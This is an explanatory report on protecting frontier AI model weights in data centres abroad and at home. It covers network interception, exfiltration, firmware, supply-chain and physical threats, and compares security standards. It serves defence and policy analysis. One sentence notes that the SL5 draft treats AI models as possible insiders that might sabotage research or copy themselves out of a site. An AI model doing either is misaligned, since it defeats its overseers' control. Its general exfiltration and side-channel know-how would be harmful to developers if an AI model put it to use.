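Developers connect their data centres so that several can work on one model, and they send finished weights to the sites that will run them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, warns that such connections expose a site's internal network to public infrastructure. Attackers there can intercept traffic or impersonate each end of the connection to the other. Some companies use dedicated fibre, which they don't share with other customers, but the cable still runs for long distances outside any fence.

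If the developer sent weights unencrypted, an intruder at the carrier could copy them. Encryption leaves only the timing and size of the transfer visible, but a transfer of a terabyte or two to an inference site suggests that a new model has arrived, which can help a waiting attacker decide when to act.

An attacker can also use the network to move stolen weights out of a site. The agencies found that intruders hid stolen data in the traffic of busy systems. If a site sends out one gigabit per second of legitimate traffic, a thief who added 1 per cent to that flow could remove a terabyte in about nine days. However, controlling the carrier does not give a thief access to the weights, and it does not guarantee that the thief can remove them, because a site can cap how much data leaves.

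### Passwords and phones

An intruder with a stolen password can log in as a member of staff, and the site's records may show nothing unusual. In the carrier intrusions, the attackers collected passwords by copying login traffic, much of it weakly protected or unprotected, from the routers it passed through. Carriers also hold network diagrams, lists of equipment and suppliers, and some customers' passwords, which could help someone plan an attack on a data centre.

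Known defenses against password theft, such as the hardware keys and second approvals that Anthropic planned in 2024, make a password alone nearly useless. A carrier also cannot read passwords inside a properly encrypted session. The danger is mostly in anything the site's owners forgot to bring up to that standard, such as an old account for a maintenance contractor.

Phone records show who works at a site and when, and whom an engineer calls late at night. The agencies warned that data from these intrusions could let Chinese intelligence services follow their targets' communications and movements around the world. An intruder in the carrier's network may also be able to listen to ordinary calls and read text messages, including login codes. The intruder can't read messages in end-to-end encrypted apps or files on the phone without also getting spyware onto the device. Surveillance of this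 sort helps a state choose whom to bribe, blackmail or deceive, but the state gets the weights this way only if one of those people is able to hand them over and does so.

The attacker may not have to break into a carrier in the host country. Phone companies use an old signalling system called SS7 to pass calls and messages between networks. Gallagher reports that a 2022 study for CISA listed SS7 among the weaknesses of American networks and warned that they "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". CISA kept the study from the public for four years. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to break into the carriers.

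### Interception systems built for the police

Many countries require carriers to build in a way for police and intelligence agencies to intercept communications, usually with a court order. These systems attract spies because they collect sensitive information in one place. Accounts differ on how far the Salt Typhoon hackers got into the American systems. ASIS International lists the systems themselves among the things the hackers obtained, while the FBI and CISA said only that the hackers copied certain information subject to police requests. Copying a list of surveillance targets is a much smaller feat than gaining the ability to order new wiretaps.

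The list of targets might be more useful to someone trying to steal weights. If the host state's security service is watching a suspicious contractor at a data centre, an intruder who can read the list can warn the contractor. That makes the thieves harder to catch, which matters to a developer that is counting on the host's police to protect the site. The interception system gives no access to the data centre's machines and can't decrypt traffic that the customer encrypted.

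### The management network

An intruder who reaches the management network is much closer to the weights. Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it can change start-up settings and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. Researchers have found weaknesses in these controllers that allow full remote access or let an attacker move from the controller into the server. Malicious firmware can remain after the owner wipes the server and reinstalls everything.

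A weak national network could do the most damage by letting an intruder into a data centre's management network, but the intruder would have to get there from the carrier. At a well-run site, the management network is separate from the internet, so a compromised carrier has no direct path into it. The most likely way in is a connection that someone opened for convenience, such as a supplier's link for remote repairs. Intruders have already used trusted links between carriers and their customers to enter other networks. The official account includes no case of such a link leading to an AI data centre's management controllers.

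### Supplier updates

Every site has to accept new software from outside, so an attacker who compromises a supplier can get the site to install malicious code. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component called torchtriton into the software that accompanies PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Hardware suppliers are also targets. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and say that demand has left it little time to mature.

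This route depends less on a country's network than most of the others do. Suppliers digitally sign their updates, and a site that checks signatures will reject an update that someone altered on the way. A corrupted update from an American supplier is as dangerous in Virginia as in Singapore. The host country matters more if local firms supply or maintain part of the site. An intruder who controls the connection can still hold updates back, which leaves known flaws open for longer. That delay helps the intruder, since the carrier intruders had so much success with known flaws, but a site that notices missing updates can fetch them another way.

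### Power and connections

Volt Typhoon, another group linked to China, is known for getting into power, water and transport systems and staying there. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built this system after American authorities cracked down on an earlier one. The operation lasted three years, and DiMolfetta's sources say it affected utilities and US Department of Energy facilities.

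Losing power, cooling or connections can expose a data centre's model weights if staff weaken security during the emergency. They may let in unchecked repair crews, switch to a backup link with weaker protection, or turn off a security control that is slowing the recovery. A site can rehearse for such an emergency, but an attacker who has spent years inside the local grid can choose when to cause one. The outage itself stops the model without copying its weights, so it would mainly harm the host country, whose hospitals and ministries might depend on the model.

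### The case that the network should not matter

Many security engineers would respond to most of this by building the site properly rather than avoiding the country. They already assume that every outside network is hostile. Under this approach, usually called zero trust, each user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, wherever it connects from. Guo and Tomlinson claim that zero trust keeps an attacker from stealing an AI model "even if one component is compromised". If the developer encrypts everything and trusts no carrier, a country's compromised carriers add no new risk. American carriers had intruders too, and developers did not move their weights out of the United States.

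The engineers are right as far as reading traffic goes. Two machines that share a secret 256-bit key can encrypt their traffic so that only a holder of the key can read it. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. The same methods let the receiver detect any change to the data in transit. An intruder who controlled every router between two sites and recorded a complete transfer of the weights would have a terabyte of data that they couldn't read without the key.

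A state that records encrypted traffic could keep it and try to decrypt it later. For example, a large quantum computer might break the older methods machines use to agree on a shared key. Newer methods resist the known quantum attacks. Weights also lose much of their value within a few years, so later decryption is a smaller worry for them than for diplomatic cables.

Encryption leaves four problems, and a permeable network makes each of them somewhat worse.

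The endpoints are the first concern because a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment can read them. The intruder can then encrypt the stolen copy before sending it out, which hides the theft from the defenders. Security equipment at the edge of a protected network can also let intruders in. Some of the flaws that the carrier intruders exploited were in firewalls and remote-access products.

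A weak national network can also expose the weights by helping a state recruit insiders. A state that has monitored the staff's phones for two years will have a better idea of whom to approach. Encrypting a link does not stop a corrupt engineer who is authorised to use it. Guo and Tomlinson note that insiders at an AI data centre work with huge volumes of data on very fast connections, so a thief among them could move a lot of data quickly.

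Encrypting the weights means guarding a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of data. The key is easier to lock away but also far easier to steal, because a limit on outgoing data that would stop a weight file will not stop something shorter than a text message. The carrier matters most directly here, since an attacker who recorded the encrypted weights in transit and later steals the key has the model without ever moving the large file out of the site. Modern protocols reduce this risk by using a fresh key for each session and deleting it afterwards, but only if the machines at both ends actually do so.

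Availability is beyond encryption altogether, since no cipher can make a carrier deliver the traffic.

The objection therefore answers the developer's simplest worry, that hostile carriers will read the weights in transit. It is less effective against the fear that a state will combine several partial advantages over a long time, and it assumes that somebody has built the good design. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards and best practices. Their draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power, supply chain and staff to separate work, although those are among the things that encryption protects least. A developer has good reason to discount the national network if its site is strong, but not if it is considering a host's ordinary commercial data centre.

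### The unsettled question of long-distance links

Encrypting a link may not be enough to protect it against the strongest states. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for two encryption devices in series on links between protected facilities, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It still lists as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance connections against such states, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series".

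A second device from a different supplier adds less protection if both devices can share a flaw. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices fail is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance of a flaw common to both, perhaps in a chip or software that both suppliers use, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 500. A third or fourth device with the same shared part would barely reduce that chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could supply real ones. An SL5-class attacker can also try to create the common flaw by spending years working on both suppliers.

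Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether commercially validated encryptors are good enough, or whether developers need the type that the US National Security Agency approves for classified information. They have not decided how to provide backups for encryptors that shut the link down when they fail. Shutting down protects secrecy, but it lets an attacker who can trigger failures cut the site off.

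The draft currently keeps large transfers off the network. Each weight enclave, the isolated part of a site where systems may access the weights directly, must sit within a single facility. When data bound for another enclave exceeds the limit on outgoing data, staff must carry it there on encrypted drives. If long-distance links prove impossible to secure, Thiergart and colleagues expect this rule to constrain or even rule out training across distant sites.

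A host that wants only inference would be much less affected by this. Its site needs a new set of weights a few times a year, and a courier can bring a terabyte or two on a guarded drive. But a courier cannot carry users' requests and the model's answers, so the connection to its own users may be the hardest one for a host state to secure. The draft describes a network with no outside connections, for developing, training and using models internally, so it does not settle how a hospital or a ministry would reach a model held at that level.

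## Is a data centre at home safer than one abroad?

Intruders got into American carriers as well as foreign ones. Yet almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Most developers of leading closed models are American, so for them "home" means the United States. A developer that turns down a foreign host because of its networks must believe that a site at home is safer in some other way.

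Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens a nine-month research project with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has an interest in the answer. The paper sorts the dangers of a foreign site into theft or sabotage, the host state's legal powers, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. Brookings doesn't think any of these necessarily rules out foreign hosting, and it hasn't yet estimated how likely each one is. It expects the risk to vary with who operates the site, what the site is used for, and how closely the host state's aims match America's.

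### Spies and courts

An intelligence service that steals from a data centre in another country has to avoid that country's police. In its own country, it can ask the police for help, and it may influence which guards, electricians and telephone engineers get clearance to work at the site. This advantage is why RAND warned about countries whose intelligence services operate against targets within their own borders.

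American agencies pose less of a threat to an American developer than foreign ones do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that the US constitution keeps American agencies from spying on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such limit. American agencies also have little need to steal a model that they can buy. Many allied services have little need to steal it either, and they would risk a quarrel with Washington if caught. Still, Brookings notes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which don't always serve American interests.

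A government may not need spies if it has compelled access, the legal power to make a company hand over data or alter its operations. It can claim this power over anything on its territory and over its own companies wherever they work, so two governments can have a claim over the same data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, or 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. These figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024 and they could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value.

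The United States and China both have laws that reach data their companies hold abroad. If an American cloud company runs a site in Germany, both the American and German governments can make demands of it. An American developer that moves weights abroad therefore remains subject to demands from its own government and becomes subject to demands from the host government as well.

A home government has real power over an AI company. In February 2026 American officials gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow the military unrestricted use of its model. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that they threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and use the software without the company's agreement. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), officials would have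 used the law to make Anthropic tailor the model to the military's needs. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not who kept the weights, but a government that can order a company to adapt its model is not far from being able to order it to hand over a copy of the weights.

### Drones

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The drones hit the UAE sites directly, and a strike near the Bahrain site damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

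Six months later, AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still access.

If a data centre were wrecked, a developer with other copies of the weights would lose chips and revenue, but not its model. As with a power failure, the risk of theft comes during the recovery, when repair crews enter a building whose doors and alarms no longer work. Encrypted drives would protect the weights as long as the keys were stored elsewhere.

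Brookings lists defences such as reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defence, but doubts that they would reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones. No agreement with the host state can guarantee a building's physical safety. The UAE was considering underground data centres by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Insurers reacted faster, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. In their financial model, though, a UAE site's returns would be only 1.7 per cent below an American site's in a short war and 7.8 per cent below in a long one, so financial risk alone may not deter developers.

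Data centres in the United States are far from Iran's drones but open to sabotage. Harris and Harris took former special forces soldiers to an American data centre, and one of them judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris withheld the method from the published study, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They also say that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. In a survey cited by the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024, though this measures their concern more than the actual danger.

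A data centre's location affects its risk of physical attack more than most other risks, but hosting it in a partner country does not protect it. Iran said it struck Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain, both American partners, because of the company's ties to the American military.

### Who else is in the building?

In a colocation site, a developer shares the building with other tenants. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that colocation sites make up more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. This suggests that most computing happens in larger buildings with a single user. Colocation matters more for inference, since a host that wants a local copy of a model may offer a few rows in a shared hall.

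American companies sometimes rent data-centre space beside Chinese companies, which Chinese law can oblige to help the country's intelligence services. Shah and Feldman worry more about people with legitimate access to the room than about hacking. Servers need constant replacement, and local contractors on short contracts often do the work. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could hide a listening device near a rack or swap a part for an altered one. Shared management and cooling systems also have flaws that sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems or disrupt them. Landlords rarely tell tenants who else is on the floor, and tenants have little choice of space because vacancies are near zero.

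A listening device near a rack could pick up the faint electrical and radio signals that chips give off as they work. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that AI chips are probably poorly defended against this and that an attacker could use the signals to infer encryption keys. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which someone worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. Copying a terabyte of weights this way would be much harder. Harris and Harris think some states might be able to do it under certain conditions, but their reasons are redacted.

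Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. They describe no case of a tenant stealing weights, and American data centres house some of the same tenants, including the three Chinese state carriers. In 2026 the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, advanced proposals that could stop those carriers from running data centres in the country, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. The proposals would also stop other carriers from connecting to the Chinese carriers' facilities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) explains.

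A developer can avoid most of this trouble in either country by occupying a whole building and choosing its contractors. That costs more than renting a few racks, and a small market in the host country may not justify the expense.

### Leverage over a finished site

A developer can pull out of a host country before construction, but once the data centre is built, the host government controls its power supply, its permits and the visas of visiting engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts at full capacity, so a government that can close it for a month has bargaining power over the developer.

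Brookings also warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States if a large share of America's AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, because moving away would be costly. A single inference site gives a host much less leverage, because the developer can erase the weights, serve the same customers from another country and withhold its next model. The main risk is that a host that wants the weights could seize the machines before the developer can erase them.

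The home government has more leverage than any host country because it has power over the whole company. Axios reports that in the February dispute the Pentagon also threatened to cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a supply-chain risk. Neither keeping every copy of the weights in the United States nor moving them abroad would have reduced this pressure.

### How secure are American sites?

The best-known case against assuming that data centres at home are safe is a year-long study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers at AI companies, intelligence professionals and builders of data centres, and visited one data centre in November 2024. In a redacted version published in April 2025, they concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated all of America's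 frontier AI developers.

Their most specific evidence about weights comes from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that could give users access to the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers undetected. He said that managers knew of the flaws for months without acting, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. The study also repeats insiders' claims, from the brothers' earlier work, that states were regularly stealing leading models. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, written for TIME, Perrigo adds that the brothers learned of one attack that stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. OpenAI told him that the claims about its own security "appear outdated".

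The study's other main concern is Chinese-made parts. It reports that most transformer substations contain Chinese components that someone could use for sabotage, and that China dominates the supply of several other parts. It also states that Chinese-made transformers have contained hidden electronics, and links to a news item from the broadcaster CBN as its source. A compromised transformer could shut down a data centre, but it offers no obvious way to reach the weights. The small management controllers inside servers do offer one, and ASPEED makes about 70 per cent of them. ASPEED is Taiwanese, so the fear is that Chinese agents have infiltrated it or will.

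The study has serious limits. Its sources are mostly anonymous, and redactions hide the reasoning behind several of its strongest claims. The brothers inspected one site, chosen by whoever gave them access, and they say that security varies widely between companies. Most importantly, they did not compare American sites with foreign ones, so although they make a good case that security at American sites is weak, they don't show that it is no better than security abroad.

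Many security weaknesses would exist wherever the weights were hosted. A data centre in Norway or Singapore would probably contain the same management controllers as one in the United States, and a corrupt employee in San Francisco could reach a copy at home or abroad. For research know-how, the weakest point may be the developer's offices. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human methods of stealing know-how, such as recruiting staff or drawing them into careless conversation, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. A foreign inference site adds little to this risk because it holds little of the know-how.

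### What has changed since 2025

Plans for secure sites have improved faster than the rules. One expert told the Harris brothers that it would take at least 18 months to two years to implement RAND's SL4, which protects against ordinary operations by leading states. Several experts thought that SL5 would need new buildings. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for inference sites that should withstand advanced states and that a builder could construct with proven technology. Such a design does not have to be built in the United States. The US government has also begun the data centre security work that IAPS wanted from it, with the draft by Guo and Tomlinson.

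The United States still has few binding rules on AI security. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that state laws in California and New York required cyber defences only in general terms, and that CISA was short of staff after layoffs. He thought China's motive for theft was growing, because it could not try out restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos without stealing them. In August ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, was still asking the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure.

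Locating a data centre in the United States does not yet guarantee that it is free of Chinese parts. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting the sale of Chinese equipment to American data centres, but that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. By April the White House was reportedly considering a wider import ban that would cover data centres (Curry, 2026, *Trump Eyes Sweeping Expansion of China Tech Ban Across Critical Infrastructure*).

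### Allies, neutral states and likely thieves

The risks of hosting abroad vary widely by country. An ally with strong intelligence agencies, such as Britain, has the skill to steal weights but little reason to, and its agencies can help the developer by vetting staff and warning of foreign operations. The main added risks are that the allied government compels access to the weights and that another state has penetrated the network there. Legal guarantees reduce the first risk, since an allied government would damage its reputation by breaking them. A well-built site that the developer runs itself removes much of the network risk.

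A neutral state that buys technology from both sides may not want to steal the weights itself, but Chinese firms may have supplied its phone network, or may maintain the data centre's cooling or rent the next hall. New America's *The Neglected Security Gaps in the Global Race for Sovereign AI* raises this concern about the UAE, in a region where China has invested heavily. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, expects AI sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable, though it does not think Western sites are on course to resist advanced states either. The useful remedies are mostly practical: sole use of the building, equipment the developer has chosen and inspected, and the developer's own staff for any work near the weights. If the state is also close to a war, the developer may lose the site, so the only services and data it keeps there should be ones it could restore elsewhere.

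These remedies fail when the host state is itself likely to steal the weights. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order local staff to cooperate and keep quiet, and its customs officers can open replacement parts on the way in. A contract offers little protection if the government controls the court that would enforce it. The developer can instead offer remote access, or an older model whose theft would matter less. Placing current weights there would make sense only if the chips could keep them secret from whoever controls the building.

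### The border or the building?

In a simple model, let *s* be the yearly chance that outsiders steal the weights, which a better site can reduce, and *h* the yearly chance that the host state steals them, which depends mostly on the country. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*). The table uses invented values, with *s* at 10 per cent for an ordinary commercial site and 1 per cent for a well-built one.

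| Host state | Chance that the state steals the weights (*h*) | Total at an ordinary site | Total at a well-built site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Ally | 1% | 10.9% | 2% |
| Neutral state | 3% | 12.7% | 4% |
| Likely thief | 20% | 28% | 20.8% |

With these numbers, a well-built site in an allied or neutral country is much safer than an ordinary one at home. In the state that steals weights, a tenfold reduction in the risk from outsiders cuts the total risk by only about a quarter. The choice of country also matters more as sites improve. Moving from home to an ally raises the risk by less than a tenth at an ordinary site but doubles it at a well-built one. A developer with excellent sites at home therefore has more reason to be selective about countries than one with mediocre sites at home.

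The values for *h* are guesses, and a developer could reasonably choose a higher one for an ally. But the well-built allied site would be as risky as the ordinary home site only if the ally had about a 9 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year. That is hard to believe of a government that can buy access and would lose a great deal if caught.

Developers also have to weigh the quality of protection against speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. If SL4 protection held up an opening by the 18 months to two years that the Harris brothers' expert suggested, the delay would cost between $825 million and $1.1 billion. Designing the protection in from the start would avoid much of that cost, since the work could proceed alongside construction. A developer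 in a hurry will be tempted to use any building that has power, at home or abroad.

For most countries that could plausibly host a frontier model, the risk of theft depends more on the quality of the site than on which country it is in. The country matters most when its own government wants to steal the weights, and it also matters when a nearby war could destroy the building. Security is therefore not a good enough reason for a developer to refuse an ally's well-built site while keeping the same weights in an ordinary American one.

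## Which security standard would a host have to meet?

If a site's quality matters more than its country, a host needs to know what a developer would accept as a well-built site. At the end of 2026, no finished standard for this exists. The US government has two baselines for cloud computing, but they were written for other purposes. An industry group has drafted a detailed standard for defending against the strongest attackers, and NIST has published an analysis that may become a standard. RAND and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, have each presented another document but appear not to have released the text.

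### The government's cloud baselines

American agencies buy much of their computing from private companies, which must follow rules for protecting the government's data. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has a High baseline for unclassified data whose loss could do severe damage. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret data. Both standards draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, or controls. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of measures for SL5, IL6 includes all of FedRAMP High and adds three sets of requirements for military and classified systems.

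These baselines grade a system by the sensitivity of its data, while RAND's levels grade it by the attacker it should stop, so there is no exact conversion between them. The Defense Department presumably expects foreign spies to target its secret files, but a developer can't tell from IL6 approval whether a site could stop an SL4 attack, which RAND describes as a hundred specialists working for a year. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft on IL6 and plan to add to it, so they evidently think IL6 falls short of SL5.

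A foreign host would also struggle to get the certificate. Under FedRAMP, a private assessor usually examines the service, and the US government then authorises it for use by its agencies. The Defense Department grants IL6 approval itself. A host that doesn't sell to the US government can adopt the same controls, but it has no obvious way to get them approved.

Some hosts could start from a framework of their own. Britain, for example, has the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. The programme for a July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on applying that framework to a leading AI supercomputer. A developer would still have to decide whether to trust a British assessment as much as an American one.

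### What ordinary standards miss

A commercial data centre is more likely to hold ISO 27001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor describes and tests a company's controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined both, along with SP 800-53 and several other common standards. It found that they work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for training frontier models.

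One gap in ordinary standards is their coverage of traffic inside the building. They focus on data entering and leaving a site, and rely on security equipment to inspect it. In a training cluster, most data moves between the AI chips, in volumes that make such inspection impractical, so an intruder who gets past the outer defences may meet few further checks.

The management network is another weak point, because one break-in there can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating it as a "Tier-0 network", the class that organisations reserve for systems that control all the others. Many components also run their own firmware, which the site's operator has to trust. Few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

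The standards also don't treat model weights as a distinct kind of critical data. Engineers save checkpoints during training in case a run fails, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. An organisation that protects checkpoints like ordinary backups leaves valuable files poorly guarded, and an auditor working from a standard checklist might never ask where those copies are. The field also has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering.

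Two more gaps matter mainly against capable attackers. Monitoring tools that work on an office network may not keep up with an AI cluster, and managers may hesitate to stop a suspicious machine because lost computing time is expensive. Common standards also rarely require protection against the electrical and radio signals that chips give off, except in buildings for classified work.

The analysis covers training sites with one owner and one user, so parts of it fit an inference host poorly. An inference site has no series of checkpoints to protect, but it holds the finished weights, and the concerns about management networks, firmware and stray signals still fully apply. Security is harder when several parties share a data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the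 operator has to protect its machines from both. A host's SOC 2 report may reassure its users but give the model's owner very little assurance about the weights.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed attempt to fill these gaps is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit founded a year earlier, and its technical working groups have about 100 members. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

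The draft assumes the same attacker as RAND's definition of SL5, one with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It also treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site, but it doesn't yet contain measures specific to that danger.

The document is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it keeps NIST's controls and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay directs organisations to focus on operations involving the most sensitive models or their encryption keys. For anything done to the weights, one of the two people must hold the draft's highest internal clearance.

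Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A company that waits until it needs SL5 to order suitable chips or design a shielded building will be too late.

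The draft's intended use is its most awkward feature for a host. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it chiefly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, on a network with no outside connections. A country that wants a model for its hospitals needs almost the opposite. Thiergart's May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, listed as an unsolved problem whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

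RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure inference data centres is meant to reach SL5 with existing technology, but only by limiting connections, fixing the software in advance and restricting physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits rule out many other uses. Adapting an existing building looks less promising. In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) report a security practitioner's view that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". A defence ministry might therefore get an SL5 model years before a national health service does.

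Staffing is harder abroad than at home. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the top level may enter the most protected areas without an escort. Two authorised people must be present in those areas at all times. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to vet people who are not American citizens or who work in international offices, which could mean nearly everyone at a foreign site. They also doubt that private vetting is enough against such a strong attacker. A host government could offer help from its security service, which can see records that no company can. But the host state might itself try to steal the weights, and accepting its help would give it a say in who works near them.

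The draft also lets a site's security chief certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. It may be tolerable when the developer owns the site, since the developer bears much of the loss if its own officer is wrong, but a developer would have much less reason to accept a host's self-certification.

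### What NIST, CAISI and RAND are preparing

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, has more official weight than the SL5 Standard but contains fewer requirements that a host could be tested against. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and identifies the threats that are new or worse in AI data centres. It recommends good practices, such as designing a site from the start so that its security can be checked, but sets no pass-or-fail controls.

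The draft is voluntary for private companies, but that may change. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, later became requirements in federal contracts. An American cloud company that changed its practices to keep federal business might use the same practices at its sites abroad, so the draft could influence foreign hosts that have no dealings with the US government.

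Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, also presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at the July workshop, and Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an "SL3 Standard". NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop standards for these sites, so both talks probably preview upcoming documents. If RAND uses its existing scale, an SL3 standard will address criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. That would give hosts a useful minimum, but it wouldn't resolve the concern about a permeable national network, because a capable state is a stronger attacker than SL3 is designed to stop.

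| Standard | Attacker assumed | Scope | Status in December 2026 | Who can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | None specified; graded by the harm a breach would do | Cloud services for US agencies, unclassified data | In force | Private assessor, then the US government |
| Impact Level 6 | None specified; graded by the secrecy of the data | Cloud services holding US secret data | In force | US Defense Department |
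| RAND's SL3 standard | Going by its name, syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Not public | Presented in July 2026 | Not public |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Training, research and internal use of frontier models; long-lead measures only | Draft; aims at 2028 or 2029 | The site's own security chief, for now |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Everyone from ordinary criminals to states | Computing systems only, not buildings, power, suppliers or staff | Draft; voluntary | Nobody, as it has no controls to certify |
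| CAISI's framework | Not public | AI data centres | Presented in July 2026 | Not public |

None of the six is a standard for SL4, the level at which the national network starts to matter and the one a developer would most plausibly demand for a current model. The closest substitute is the list of SL4 measures in RAND's 2024 report. A host that had to order a building now could start with the IL6 controls, add the SL4 measures, and follow the SL5 draft for anything it could not change later, such as shielding and the choice of chips. It should expect to argue with each developer over the result.

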